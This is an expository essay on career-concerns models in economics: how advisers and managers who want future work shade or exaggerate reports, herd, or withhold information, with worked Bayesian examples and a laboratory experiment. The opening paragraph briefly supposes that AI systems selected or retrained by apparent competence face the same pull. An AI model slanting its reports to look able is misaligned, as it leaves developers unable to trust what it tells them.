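# Career concerns and the distortion of reports by agents who want future assignments

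## How future work can reward the appearance of competence

Career concerns are the incentives that arise because people's conduct today affects their reputation, and therefore their future work or pay. Economists began modeling them around 1980 for company managers, and later applied the idea to stock analysts, economic forecasters, consultants and politicians. It may also apply to AI systems if their developers select or retrain them according to how competent they look. In many jobs career concerns are useful, because people who want a better position later work harder now. But they can distort advice, because saying what one knows is not always the best way to look well informed.

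Suppose a client pays an adviser a fixed fee to predict whether a company's shares will rise. She owns none of the shares and earns the same fee whatever she predicts, so neither gives her a reason to misreport what she believes. But the client will hire her again next year only if he thinks she is able, and he will judge that by comparing her prediction with what the shares did. If her own information points to an outcome that everyone thinks unlikely, she may hesitate to report it.

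The adviser is the agent, the person or system that holds private information and reports on it. The client is the evaluator, who judges the agent's competence and decides on her future work. Her ability is the fixed quality of her information, which he cannot see and has to infer, and her reputation is his current belief about that ability. Suppose his prior belief is 50% that she is able, and that an able adviser predicts the shares correctly 80% of the time and an ordinary one 60%. If her prediction comes true, Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) gives him a posterior belief of 0.4/0.7, or about 57%. If it fails, his posterior is 0.1/0.3, or about 33%. He expects her to be right 70% of the time, so the two posteriors, weighted 70 to 30, average back to 50%. The posteriors always average to the prior when the evaluator reads the evidence correctly,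 so no agent can expect, on average, to raise such an evaluator's opinion.

These calculations assume that the client knows how the agent turns information into predictions. If he thinks she is honest when she is not, he will draw the wrong conclusions. Economists therefore look for an equilibrium, in which the agent cannot do better given how the evaluator interprets her reports, and the evaluator interprets them correctly given how she behaves. An equilibrium is truthful if the agent reports what she knows and the evaluator expects her to.

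The client could keep score of the agent's forecasts, for example by checking her calibration, which is how closely her stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If she is well calibrated, 80% of the claims she makes with 80% confidence come true. Calibration alone is a weak test. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which days will be wet. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is more demanding. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so expects a penalty of 0.21. Saying 90% instead would raise the expected penalty to 0.25, and claiming certainty would raise it to 0.30. In general, someone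 who believes q but states p expects a penalty of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q. A reward that gives the best expected score for stating one's true belief is called a proper scoring rule.

An adviser who was paid by the Brier score and cared about nothing else would do best to report honestly. But a client deciding whom to rehire judges what sort of adviser she is from what she said and what happened, rather than by a formula fixed in advance. The statement that makes him think best of her may not be her true belief.

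### Effort, and why the evaluator is not fooled

The first models dealt with managers' effort rather than their reports. Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that the labour market would discipline managers without elaborate contracts, because managers care what future employers will think of them. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, first published in 1982, formalised that argument and found that it held only under narrow conditions.

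In Holmstrom's model a manager's output in each period t is the sum of three things:

y_t = η + a_t + ε_t

Here η is the manager's ability, a_t is effort, which only the manager sees, and ε_t is luck. At the start neither the manager nor the market knows η, and both believe it is normally distributed with mean m_1 and precision h_1. (Precision is one divided by the variance, so a high precision means a confident belief.) Luck averages zero and has precision h_ε. Employers pay in advance, and competition among them pushes the wage up to the output they expect. No contract ties pay to results, so good work today can earn the manager money only by raising later wages.

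After each period the market revises its estimate of his ability. It first subtracts the effort it expected, a*_t, from output, which leaves z_t = y_t − a*_t. It then takes a weighted average of the old estimate and this new evidence:

m_{t+1} = (h_t × m_t + h_ε × z_t) / (h_t + h_ε), with h_{t+1} = h_t + h_ε

If both precisions are 1 at the start, the new evidence in the first period gets a weight of 1/(1 + 1), so an extra unit of output raises the manager's assessed ability by 1/2. The market is then more confident, with a precision of 2, so an extra unit in the second period raises the assessment by only 1/(2 + 1), or 1/3. In the third period, an extra unit raises it by 1/4. The first period's extra unit still accounts for 1/3 of a unit in the estimate after two periods and 1/4 after three, because the estimate is in effect an average over the whole record.

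The manager therefore has a reason to work. Ignoring luck, suppose the market puts his ability at zero and expects one unit of effort. If he supplies it, output is 1, the market subtracts 1, and his reputation doesn't change. If he slacks, output is 0, the market still subtracts 1, and his assessed ability falls by a half. Working twice as hard as expected would raise it by a half, but the market has already worked out how much effort is worth his while and expects that much. He has to do the work even though it fools no one. Hermalin and Weisbach compare him to Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who must run to stay in the same place. Economists call this signal jamming, which means unobserved action that shifts the evidence from which the evaluator infers ability. The term seems to go back to a 1986 paper by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole.

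How hard the manager works depends on how much a unit of output will add to his future wages. Hermalin and Weisbach calculate this for a ten-year career, with both precisions at 1 and each year's income valued at 90% of the previous year's. In the first year, a unit of output adds 1.35 units to the present value of his future wages. That unit is worth only 1 to society, so he works harder than is efficient. Extending their formula to later years gives a return of almost exactly 1 in the second year, 0.78 in the third and 0.09 in the ninth. In the tenth year the return is zero, so he makes no effort. Fama's conclusion holds in one special case, where ability keeps drifting, so that the market never finishes learning about it, and the manager values future income as highly as present income.

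No one can test the model directly, because it assumes that effort can't be observed. The best indirect evidence that Hermalin and Weisbach collect comes from investment funds, where outsiders can see both results and fees. In a typical private equity fund, the future fees that a better record attracts are worth 63% as much to the managers as their direct incentive pay. In a typical hedge fund, they are worth about three times as much. The ratio in hedge funds falls from 5.5 for new funds to 3.3 for three-year-old ones, which is consistent with investors learning most at the beginning. These figures measure how strongly performance affects managers' future fees. They don't show whether managers behave differently as a result, though it would be odd if managers ignored a reward of that size.

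### When ability means having good information

So far the agent has influenced his reputation by doing something useful. In the second half of the paper, Holmstrom removes effort from the model and considers a manager who chooses investments. Career concerns look much worse in this case.

He first argues that any project the manager proposes will raise or lower the manager's reputation, depending on whether it succeeds, and that these changes average to zero, as they did for the adviser and her shares. If the manager's future wage is proportional to his reputation, investing exposes him to risk without raising his expected wage. A manager who dislikes risk would therefore rather tell the firm that he found no worthwhile project, and the firm cannot show otherwise.

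A second example does not rely on a dislike of risk. A single project will gain or lose 1. If the manager has talent, the project succeeds with probability s, which only he sees. If he has none, the number he sees is uninformative and the project succeeds with probability one half. Before he looks, every value of s between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The firm would like him to invest whenever s is above one half. Talent in this example is the quality of the manager's information, and Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, credit Holmstrom with the first reputational model that treats talent this way.

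Suppose the prior chance that the manager is talented is one half, and the firm assumes he invests exactly when it would want him to. Holmstrom's formulas then give him a reputation of 0.6 after a success and 0.33 after a failure. If he doesn't invest, it stays at 0.5. A manager who sees an s barely above one half has about an even chance of success, so investing leaves him with an expected reputation of about 0.47. His reputation suffers because the firm judges him as it would the average manager who invests, whose project is much more promising than his. He does better not to invest until s passes 0.75, so he holds back half of the projects the firm would want.

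Once the firm knows that he invests only above 0.75, it takes a failure as an even worse sign, since a talented manager would have had such strong evidence. That raises his cutoff to 0.875, then to about 0.94, and so on. In the only equilibrium, he never invests, although he is risk-neutral and many of the projects are good.

I would not expect a real firm to seize up like this, and Holmstrom himself gives reasons why the problem may be milder.

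A manager who knows that the market undervalues him may take risks to prove himself. Pay that rises steeply at the top of the talent range would also make gambling on one's reputation more attractive.

The difference between the effort and investment models matters to anyone who relies on reports. In the effort model, the evaluator estimates ability as accurately as if nobody had tried to sway him, and the employer also gets the extra output. In the investment model, the manager has valuable information that the firm never gets to use.

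An evaluator cannot correct a slanted report in the way that he subtracts expected effort. The market can work out how much effort a manager will make because each further unit is harder for her than the last, but a higher forecast is no harder to give than a lower one. If every adviser added ten points to every forecast, clients could take ten off, but if a higher forecast still made an adviser look better, she would then add twenty, and no particular amount of slant would be stable. Vaguer talk can be stable, because one message covers many different states of knowledge and clients cannot recover the missing detail. Ottaviani and Sørensen use the term "reputational cheap talk" for settings where every report is equally easy to make and the agent's only reward is a reputation for being well informed. They show that, outside some special cases, full honesty is not an equilibrium. An earlier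 paper, *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen 1999), separates the person who acts on the advice from the person who judges the adviser. Both are worse off, because the first gets a less precise forecast and the second learns only slowly how good the adviser is.

### Looking able and getting one's way

An adviser may also mislead for the more familiar reason that she wants the client to do a particular thing. In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender knows something that a receiver does not. The receiver chooses an action that affects them both, and they disagree about which action is best.

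Suppose the right amount for a client to invest is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and his adviser, who earns a commission, always wants him to invest 0.1 more than that. He can't take exact figures from her at face value, because she would then add 0.1 to each. She can still tell him credibly whether the right amount is "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3), and he then invests the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who sees exactly 0.3 wants him to invest 0.4, which is halfway between those two amounts, so she doesn't mind which word she uses. She prefers "low" if she sees less than 0.3 and "high" if she sees more. Once her bias reaches 0.25, she can't credibly tell him even whether the amount is low or high.

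Crawford and Sobel prove that in every equilibrium of their model, the sender divides the range into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth is in. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better the closer the two parties' preferences are. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

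The adviser with the fixed fee has no preference about what the client does with his money. Her reports may be just as coarse as the commission-earner's, but her motive is different, and the usual remedies don't address it. Removing the commission would completely remove the commission-earner's bias in the example, but it does nothing about an adviser who never had a commission and wants to be hired again. Her reports may also be slanted in a different direction. The commission-earner pushes for a larger investment whatever the client expects to hear, while an adviser who wants to look able has to consider those expectations, and so might slant her reports upwards for one client and downwards for another.

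The two models also differ in what the receiver sees. Crawford and Sobel's receiver has only the message when he acts, while the evaluator in reputational cheap talk later observes what happened. Ottaviani and Sørensen find in their 1999 model that if the evaluator has no outside information about the outcome, the expert cannot communicate anything. A lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a firm that asks job applicants how good they are. All of them will say they are good. A client can learn more than this from an adviser's forecast only because some forecasts will turn out wrong, and advisers with different information disagree about which ones.

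In practice, the motives often occur together. An analyst whose bank is selling the shares she covers may want clients to buy them and also want to be known as a good analyst. In a separate group of models, advisers want a reputation for having the right preferences, so they worry about seeming biased rather than ignorant. A client who catches a misleading report will usually need to know which motive produced it before he can do much to prevent another.

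## Why experts shade their reports toward what is expected

In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen work out when an adviser who wants to be rehired will report evidence for an unlikely outcome and when she will tell the client what he expects to hear.

The adviser first receives a signal, which is a piece of private evidence about the state of the world, such as whether a company's shares will rise. She then sends the client a message, which need not match the signal. Later the client sees what the shares did, and he uses her message and the outcome together to revise her reputation. She cares only about that reputation. Holmstrom's manager could avoid a test by not investing, but this adviser can't, because the client sees the outcome whatever she says. She also knows no more than he does about her own ability. (Advisers who know how good they are have an extra reason to exaggerate.)

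### Two signals and two outcomes

In the simplest version, the shares can only rise or fall and the signal can only be high or low. The adviser's ability, t, is the probability that her signal comes from a perfect source. Otherwise the signal is a coin toss and is right half the time. Her signal is therefore right with probability t + (1 − t)/2, or (1 + t)/2. In the earlier example, the able adviser was right 80% of the time, so her t is 0.6, and the ordinary one was right 60% of the time, so her t is 0.2. A client who thinks the two equally likely puts the adviser's expected ability, Et, at 0.4 and expects her signal to be right 70% of the time.

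Suppose he also believes that she reports her signal honestly. As before, a correct prediction then raises her reputation to 57% and a wrong one lowers it to 33%, whichever outcome she predicted. So she simply wants to be right, and she will predict whatever she thinks more likely. That isn't always what her signal indicates. If the shares had an 80% chance of rising before she looked, and her signal is low, Bayes' rule puts the chance of a rise at

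(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24/0.38, or about 63%.

She still expects a rise, so she predicts one. Her expected reputation is 48% if she predicts a rise and 42% if she reports the low signal. Both figures are below 50% because a signal that contradicts a likely outcome is probably wrong, and ordinary advisers receive wrong signals more often.

For her to be honest, a low signal has to make a fall at least as likely as a rise, and a high signal has to do the opposite. If q is the prior probability of a rise, both conditions hold only when

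(1 − Et)/2 ≤ q ≤ (1 + Et)/2.

With an Et of 0.4, the range is 0.3 to 0.7. The expert can be honest only within this range, where her own signal is at least as reliable as a bet on the likelier outcome.

A client who understands this will ignore her report when the prior is 80%. Her reputation then stays at 50% even when her prediction comes true, so she gains nothing by lying. But the client loses the information in her low signal, which would have changed his mind if he wanted to buy the shares only when the chance of a rise was at least 70%.

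Honesty isn't guaranteed inside the range either. There is always an equilibrium in which the client ignores the adviser, so she has no reason to be informative. In another, she reports an unexpected signal only some of the time. In this second equilibrium, with a prior of 60% and an Et of 0.4, she reports a low signal two times in three.

### Evidence that comes in degrees

The two-signal example makes honesty look easier than it usually is, because the only lie available is to reverse the prediction. Real evidence can be weak or strong, and an adviser can misstate its strength by a little. In *Professional Advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen let the signal s take any value from −1 to 1. Its sign gives the direction of the evidence and its size gives the strength. The probability density of each signal, for an adviser of ability t, is

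f(s | x, t) = (1 + s × t × x)/2,

where, in the version with two outcomes, x is 1 if the shares rise and −1 if they fall.

Take a prior of 50% and an Et of 0.4 again. A signal of 0.8 raises the adviser's belief in a rise to 66%. If the client takes her reports at face value, their formulas make the expected change in her reputation from reporting m proportional to

m(s − m)/(1 − 0.16m²).

The adviser's expected gain in reputation is zero if she truthfully reports 0.8. It is largest if she reports about 0.41, which is what an honest adviser would report if she believed a rise was 58% likely. This is because strong claims damage her reputation more when they fail than they improve it when they succeed. If she reports 0.8, a failure lowers her reputation 1.94 times as much as a success raises it, and her odds of being right are 1.94 to 1, so she expects to break even. If she reports 0.41, a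 failure lowers it only 1.39 times as much as a success raises it, but her odds of being right are the same, so she expects to gain.

Proposition 1 of *Reputational cheap talk* extends the point to almost any model with continuous signals. If the client can learn something about the adviser's ability from the signal and the outcome together, then for nearly all priors and nearly all ways of valuing reputation, the adviser will not report honestly over any range of signals. "Nearly all" means that an arbitrarily small change to the prior or to the adviser's preferences can destroy any honest equilibrium that exists, and that where none exists, a small enough change can't create one.

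The proof starts from the fact that if honesty is her best policy, a tiny lie must neither raise nor lower her expected reputation. A slightly higher report would have made her look better in some states of the world and worse in others. These effects, weighted by her beliefs, must cancel exactly at every signal. A slight change in the prior changes the weights, so the effects no longer cancel. They could continue to cancel after such changes only if the lie made no difference in any state, but then the client would learn nothing about her ability from her report. A suitable payment on top of the reputational reward could also make honesty optimal again. In the two-signal example, honesty remains her best policy over a range of priors because reversing a prediction is a large lie, which can be clearly worse than telling the truth.

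Ottaviani and Sørensen describe two special cases in which honesty survives with continuous signals. In the first, the adviser's signal is either the exact state or pure noise. Suppose she has to predict a share's closing price, to any number of decimal places, and has a tip that may be exactly right or worthless. She repeats the tip because no other number has any chance of being exactly right (Proposition 2). In the second, nobody expects one answer more than another. Suppose she has to guess where a pointer will stop on a dial, every position is equally likely, and able advisers' signals tend to fall closer to the true position. Her best guess is the signal itself, because there is no expected answer to shade it toward (Proposition 3).

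Proposition 4 gives the direction of the shading in general. If the client expects honesty, the adviser's gain from raising her report slightly is

cov[v(t), ∂ log(f(s | x, t)/f(s | x))/∂s].

Here v(t) is the value to her of being thought to have ability t. The ratio is the chance that an adviser of ability t would receive her signal, divided by the chance that an adviser of unknown ability would. She gains from a higher report if it makes the evidence look more typical of able advisers. Under the formula, she may shade her report up or down, depending on what able advisers tend to see.

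In the cases that best resemble ordinary forecasting, an adviser shades her report toward the prior expectation. Suppose everyone expects a company to earn 100 and her private evidence points to 120. Able advisers have more accurate evidence, so the client will judge her by how close hers was to actual earnings. If the evidence and the prior deserve equal weight, her best guess is 110, and she will report 110 to a client who expects to hear her raw evidence. He will average that with the 100 he already expected and end up at 105.

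Asking for her best estimate instead of her evidence doesn't solve the problem. The honest answer would now be 110, and the client would work out from it that her evidence said 120. She would rather he thought it said 110, so she tells him 105. This conservative bias holds for any prior that is symmetric around a single peak, as long as the signal's errors are also symmetric and small errors are more likely than large ones (Proposition 5). In the model where signals vary in strength and the shares can only rise or fall, every adviser wants to shade upwards when Et is 0.4 and the prior is above 70%, including those whose evidence already points to a rise.

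### Direction without strength

Those calculations assume a client who takes reports at face value. A client who knows that advisers shade their reports can rely only on vaguer messages. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that in their *Professional Advice* model, an adviser can credibly send at most two messages. She can say which way her evidence points, but not how strongly.

With a prior of 50% and an Et of 0.4, an honest adviser's belief in a rise could lie anywhere from 30% to 70%. In equilibrium she says "up" if her belief is above 50% and "down" if it is below. The client who hears "up" puts the chance of a rise at 60%, whether the adviser thinks it is 51% or 69%.

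The adviser can't add a third message. Suppose she tries to distinguish "slightly up", for signals between 0 and 0.5, from "strongly up", for signals above 0.5. The client will treat the first as an average signal of 0.25 and the second as an average of 0.75. The distinction holds only if an adviser whose signal is exactly 0.5 is indifferent between the two phrases, but she prefers "slightly up". If she says "strongly up", the client judges her as if she had better evidence than she does, and a failure will count heavily against her. Everyone with a signal below about 0.97 also prefers "slightly up". Once the client realises that only the very strongest signals lead to "strongly up", the phrase becomes riskier still, and even an adviser with a signal of 1 avoids it, for much the same reason that Holmstrom's manager stopped investing.

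Advisers may be unable to report credibly even when they can say only "up" or "down". If the prior leans toward a rise, advisers with weak evidence of a fall will say "up". "Down" then becomes a stronger claim, which deters advisers with slightly better evidence, and this continues until nobody says "down". In this model, where signals are graded, an adviser whose reputation (Et) is 0.5 can say something credible only if the prior chance of a rise is between 49.3% and 50.7%. If she could receive only two signals, the range would be 25% to 75%. With graded signals, no adviser is credible outside the range from one third to two thirds, however good her reputation. A better reputation also does not always make a message more informative. In one example, "up" from an adviser with an Et of 0.49 raises the client's belief slightly more than "up" from one with an Et of 0.5.

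The narrow range depends on the signals in this model. If signals and prior beliefs follow normal distributions, as they might in the earnings example, an adviser can always say credibly whether her evidence is above or below what people expected. Advisers aren't always limited to two messages either. Ottaviani and Sørensen construct a case with three, in which uninformed advisers are especially likely to see extreme signals, so a middling report looks better. The loss of detail is more general because it follows from the failure of exact honesty.

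The paper begins with a remark from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* that economists predict the direction of events better than their size. It suggests that economists might know more about the size than they could credibly report. The client understands how little each message means, so he is not misled on average.

### Rivals and herds

Competition might seem to help, since an adviser who says the same as everyone else can't stand out. Several experts can sometimes keep one another honest when what biases them is a stake in the client's decision. Later theorists showed that in Crawford and Sobel's setting, a client who consults several perfectly informed experts at once can learn the whole truth, even though each wants to influence his decision.

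Rivalry over reputation need not change how experts report. In Proposition 8 of *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen show that experts who report at the same time and care about how their ability compares with their rivals' behave exactly as they would with no rivals. The result assumes that the experts' errors are independent and that each expert's reward depends on the actual abilities of the group, averaged over the client's beliefs. Under these assumptions, an expert's report can change only her own reputation, and she expects her rivals' reputations to stay the same on average.

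The result doesn't cover a market in which the adviser with the highest reputation gets all the work. An adviser's reward would then depend on having a better reputation than the others, so she might try to stand out. The result also doesn't cover experts whose errors are related or who speak after hearing one another.

This literature builds on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, in which Scharfstein and Stein (1990) asked why managers copy one another's investments while ignoring substantial information of their own. In their model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest in the same kind of project. Each is either smart, with an informative signal, or dumb, with an uninformative one, and neither knows which he is. Employers in the labour market see both decisions and the outcome. The second manager may copy the first to protect his reputation, even though the investors would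 do better if he used his own signal.

Scharfstein and Stein's explanation was that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes. Moreno de Barreda's lecture slides, *Reputational Herding*, describe a version in which two smart managers always receive the same signal, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose that half of all managers are smart, that success and failure are equally likely, and that a dumb manager's signal is a coin toss. If the two managers reveal different signals, they can't both be smart, and the chance that the second is smart falls from 50% to 33%. If they reveal the same signal, it rises from 50% to 60%. A manager who agrees with his predecessor and turns out to be wrong can share the blame with him, since two smart managers might have been misled together.

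Scharfstein and Stein also argued that without this correlation the herding would disappear. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the original paper, showed that this claim depended on a special choice of prior. Scharfstein and Stein had assumed that a manager's signal, taken alone, gives no information about his ability. In the symmetric version of the model, this holds only if success and failure are exactly equally likely beforehand. With that prior, if the first manager reveals a good signal and the second has a bad one, the two signals cancel out. The second manager again puts the chance of success at 50% and has no reason to prefer either decision, so any correlation tips him toward copying.

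At any other prior, the second manager doesn't need this extra incentive to follow the first. Suppose each manager gets an independent signal that is right 70% of the time, and the project has a 60% chance of success beforehand. The first manager invests, revealing a good signal and raising the chance to 78%. The second manager's signal is bad, which lowers the chance back to 60%. Success is still more likely than failure, so he invests too. If the project gains 1 when it succeeds and loses 2 when it fails, investors who follow him lose 0.2 on average. They would have refused if they had seen both signals.

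The comment is persuasive on this point, because the second manager's own problem almost never satisfies the special condition. Even if the prior is exactly 50% for the first manager, his decision moves it before the second one chooses. Correlation does matter in some other settings, such as when the managers are considering unrelated projects. The second manager then learns nothing about his own project from the first one's choice, and only correlated signals could make him copy it. Scharfstein and Stein (2000) published a two-page reply in the same issue as the comment.

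The dispute affects how to interpret data on professional forecasters. Analysts' errors tend to be correlated. Reputation and ordinary learning from others can each produce this correlation even when analysts' information is independent, so it doesn't prove that they rely on the same faulty sources or hope to share the blame. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed that people investing their own money will eventually copy their predecessors if the earlier decisions contain more information than their own signals. With only two investors, copying is efficient because the second knows everything the first knew, whereas the second manager in the example has the same knowledge and still makes a bad investment.

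Ottaviani and Sørensen show in *Professional Advice* that when many advisers report in turn, each informative report moves the shared belief until it is so strong that the next adviser can't credibly contradict it. Later reports then add no information, even though the belief is still short of certainty and may be wrong. A client who consults fifty advisers in turn may learn something from only the first few.

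### A laboratory test

The theory is hard to test on real forecasters because a researcher would need to know what they privately believed. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2023), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, avoided this problem by running a laboratory experiment at Bocconi University in which they supplied the participants' private information themselves.

One experiment used balls with a shell and a hidden core, each either blue or orange. The core was the state of the world and the shell was the signal. Every ball in the informative urn had a core that matched its shell, while in the other urn the two colours were unrelated. Each ball was equally likely to come from either urn, and neither the reporter nor the evaluator knew which. The reporter learned the shell's colour and sent a report to the evaluator, who then saw the core and stated the probability that the ball came from the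 informative urn. Reporters earned more when this probability was higher, and evaluators earned more when it was more accurate. Reporters had to report a blue shell as blue but could report an orange shell as either colour. Before seeing the shell, they chose whether to report truthfully or always report blue.

The share of blue cores was 60% in one treatment and 80% in the other. Because the two urns were equally likely, Et was 0.5, and truthful reporting could be an equilibrium only if that share was at most 75%. The main experiment had 94 participants, who kept the same role for 64 rounds and had a randomly chosen partner in each. Meloso and colleagues based their main results on the later rounds, after participants had practiced each treatment. They also ran versions in which a computer replaced the evaluator. The table shows how often reporters misreported.

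| | 60% of cores blue | 80% of cores blue |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a blue core after an orange shell | 33% | 57% |
| Can truth be an equilibrium? | Yes | No |
| Misreporting to human evaluators | 51% | 63% |
| Misreporting to a computer that trusted every report | 34% | 66% |
| Misreporting to a computer that learned from experience | 53% | 63% |

The difference between 51% and 63% is statistically significant and in the direction the theory implies. The 51% is surprising because reporters in that treatment could have settled on telling the truth. But given how the evaluators actually behaved, misreporting lowered a reporter's expected assessment by only about 2.4 points out of 100. In the other treatment, misreporting raised it by about 10.4 points.

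Individual reporters also varied widely around these averages. About 41% misreported most of the time in both treatments, and 30% mostly told the truth in both, even when it cost them money. Only 15% switched between treatments as the theory predicts for reporters who settle on the honest equilibrium when it exists. Meloso and colleagues suggest that some of the consistently truthful reporters disliked lying. Even so, the reporters as a group revealed less information than the theory allows, whereas in experiments, advisers with a stake in the decision have usually revealed more than theory predicts.

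The evaluators did worse at adjusting to the reporters. Reporters misreported more in the 80% treatment, so evaluators should have given less weight to whether a blue report was right, but they gave it more. When a blue report turned out to be wrong, they put the chance of an informative urn at 30% on average, although the reporters' behaviour justified about 44%. They may have confused accuracy with honesty, even though someone who always says "blue" will usually be right when 80% of the cores are blue.

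The results with computerised evaluators help to explain the misreporting in the 60% treatment. When the computer treated every report as truthful, telling the truth was clearly the best strategy, and about two thirds of reporters' choices were truthful. When the computer started with no assumption about reporters' honesty and estimated it from their past behaviour, reporters misreported about as often as they did to human evaluators. Their early choices were a mix of truthful and untruthful, so the computer's estimate of their honesty never got very high, and telling the truth never had much advantage over lying.

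The experiment is good evidence that people respond to this incentive when the rules spell it out, but it can't show how strongly professional forecasters feel the same pressure. It also doesn't test the prediction that experts will report only the direction of their evidence, not its strength, because each shell had one of two colours and reporters had no information about strength to withhold.

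## When reputation leads to exaggerated forecasts

The adviser in the earnings example shaded her forecast toward 100 partly because she knew no more about her own ability than her client did. Experienced advisers usually know their ability better than their clients do, since they can compare their past forecasts with the results. An adviser who knows how good she is may have a reason to exaggerate by reporting a belief further from the expected value than her own.

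The reason is that better-informed people move further from what everyone already believes. Suppose the company's earnings have a prior mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The errors in an adviser's evidence have a standard deviation of 10 if she is ordinary and 5 if she is able. In units of 10 points, the prior has a precision of 1, and the evidence has a precision, t, of 1 for the ordinary adviser and 4 for the able one. An honest adviser gives her evidence a weight of t/(1 + t), which is 0.5 if she is ordinary and 0.8 if she is able. The variance of her estimates around the prior mean is also t/(1 + t), so an able adviser's estimates vary more.

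This difference matters most at the extremes. Only 0.5% of ordinary advisers' honest estimates are more than 20 points away from 100, compared with 2.5% of able advisers'. If half of all advisers are able, then even before a client knows what the company earned, an honest forecast of exactly 100 should lower his belief that the adviser is able from 50% to 44%. A forecast of 110 should raise it to 53%, and a forecast of 120 to 78%.

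### Advisers who know how good they are

In 1994, Trueman modelled advisers who privately know their own ability. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen credit him with being the first to consider this case, and they show that the adviser's incentive depends on how the client interprets her report.

If the client expects to hear raw evidence, an ordinary adviser who saw 120 will claim to have seen 110, her best estimate, as in the earlier example. An able adviser whose best estimate is 110 has seen 112.5, and she will also claim 110. Both shade their reports toward 100, the ordinary adviser by 10 points and the able adviser by only 2.5. Knowing her own ability makes the able adviser's conservative bias smaller but does not reverse it.

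The bias reverses if the client expects the adviser's best estimate. When neither of them knew her ability, he knew how much weight she gave her evidence, so he could infer the evidence from her estimate. He can't do this when only she knows her ability, because a forecast of 110 might come from an ordinary adviser who saw 120 or an able one who saw 112.5. A forecast far from the prior mean of 100 suggests that she trusted her evidence, which able advisers have more reason to do. Proposition 6 of the paper shows that in the normal model she gains by moving her forecast further from the prior mean, whether her estimate is above or below it.

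The client later learns the outcome, which reduces this temptation but doesn't remove it. If the company earns 115, a forecast of 115 gives the adviser a reputation of 74%, but a forecast of 120 would have given her 79%. This is because an ordinary adviser would have needed evidence of 140 to forecast 120 honestly, while an able one would have needed only 125, which is much closer to the actual earnings. An ordinary adviser whose honest estimate is 110 expects a reputation of 49% if she reports it and 53% if she reports 115. With the same estimate, an adviser who didn't know her ability would have reported 105.

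As before, a client who understands the incentive will stop taking exact figures at face value, and the adviser will have to send vaguer messages. But the client may learn more than he did from advisers who were unsure of themselves. In the two-signal example, he ignored every report when the shares had an 80% chance of rising.

Suppose instead that each adviser knows whether she is able (right 80% of the time) or ordinary (60%). After a low signal, an able adviser thinks a rise is 50% likely and an ordinary one thinks it is 73% likely. If the client expected only able advisers to predict a fall, he would conclude that anyone who predicted one was able, so every adviser would do it. Ottaviani and Sørensen describe an equilibrium in which able advisers always report a low signal and ordinary advisers sometimes do. With equal numbers of each, an ordinary adviser who gets a low signal predicts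 a fall about three times in four, although she believes a rise is much more likely. Her prediction is still useful because she did receive a low signal. A client who hears "down" lowers his estimate of a rise from 80% to 62%, so he won't buy if he requires at least a 70% chance.

The same thing happens in the model where evidence varies in strength. Proposition 7 shows that when advisers know their ability, some informative equilibrium exists at every prior, even outside the range from one third to two thirds. The ablest advisers with the strongest evidence are always confident enough to contradict the expected answer. If few others do so, the message shows that they are able, which protects their reputation even when they turn out to be wrong.

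Ordinary advisers may exaggerate in these equilibria, but able advisers often look too cautious. They send the same message as advisers with less extreme beliefs, and the client interprets it as the average belief of everyone who sends it. Because the client's interpretation is right on average, exaggeration by some senders of a message must balance caution by others.

### Managers who make the decision themselves

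Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, study a manager who makes repeated investment decisions on one project and wants to look like a fast learner. At first he exaggerates his information. Later he becomes too conservative and is unwilling to change his investments when he learns something new. This pattern comes entirely from what the market learns about his competence, and does not require pay that rises especially steeply for the best managers or any other nonlinearity in rewards.

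The market in this model sees the manager's decisions but never learns what the right decision would have been. A bold investment therefore can't hurt his reputation by failing, as a bold forecast can, and the market judges him only by how strongly he seems to have responded to his information. Early in the project, a large response suggests that he has learned a lot, but later a large change would suggest that he had not known much before.

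Unlike the adviser, the manager also cares directly about the investment, so he loses something by exaggerating. Suppose he loses the square of the distance between what he invests and what he thinks best, and gains 0.24 times the square of the distance between the prior and the belief that the market attributes to him. If he thinks the best investment is 10 above the prior, he invests 12 above it. The market knows that managers overshoot by 20%, so it divides by 1.2 and correctly concludes that he thought 10 was best. If he invested only 10 above the prior, the market would conclude that he thought 8.3 was best. If he went beyond 12, he would lose more on the investment than he would gain in reputation.

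The manager's investment reveals exactly what he believes, because each belief leads to a different investment and the market can work backwards. Ottaviani and Sørensen say that Prendergast and Stole's equilibrium is fully revealing, while theirs is coarse, because the manager has a direct stake in the decision. His exaggeration fools nobody, but he would look worse if he stopped, as would Holmstrom's manager if he stopped working hard. Shareholders learn everything he knows, but his investments are too large. A client who relies on cheap talk avoids that cost but learns less.

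### Contests for the top place

Advisers may also exaggerate because they want to beat each other. The earlier result that rivalry makes no difference doesn't apply when only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize. The *Wall Street Journal*, for example, surveyed economic forecasters twice a year and typically published an article about the winner. People may find it easier to remember who came first than how accurate everyone was.

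Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, model such a contest with a very large number of entrants. With so many of them, a forecaster wins only if she is exactly right, and she shares the prize with everyone else who is exactly right. Her expected prize from a forecast c is therefore proportional to

(how likely she thinks c is) / (how many rivals will have forecast c if c happens).

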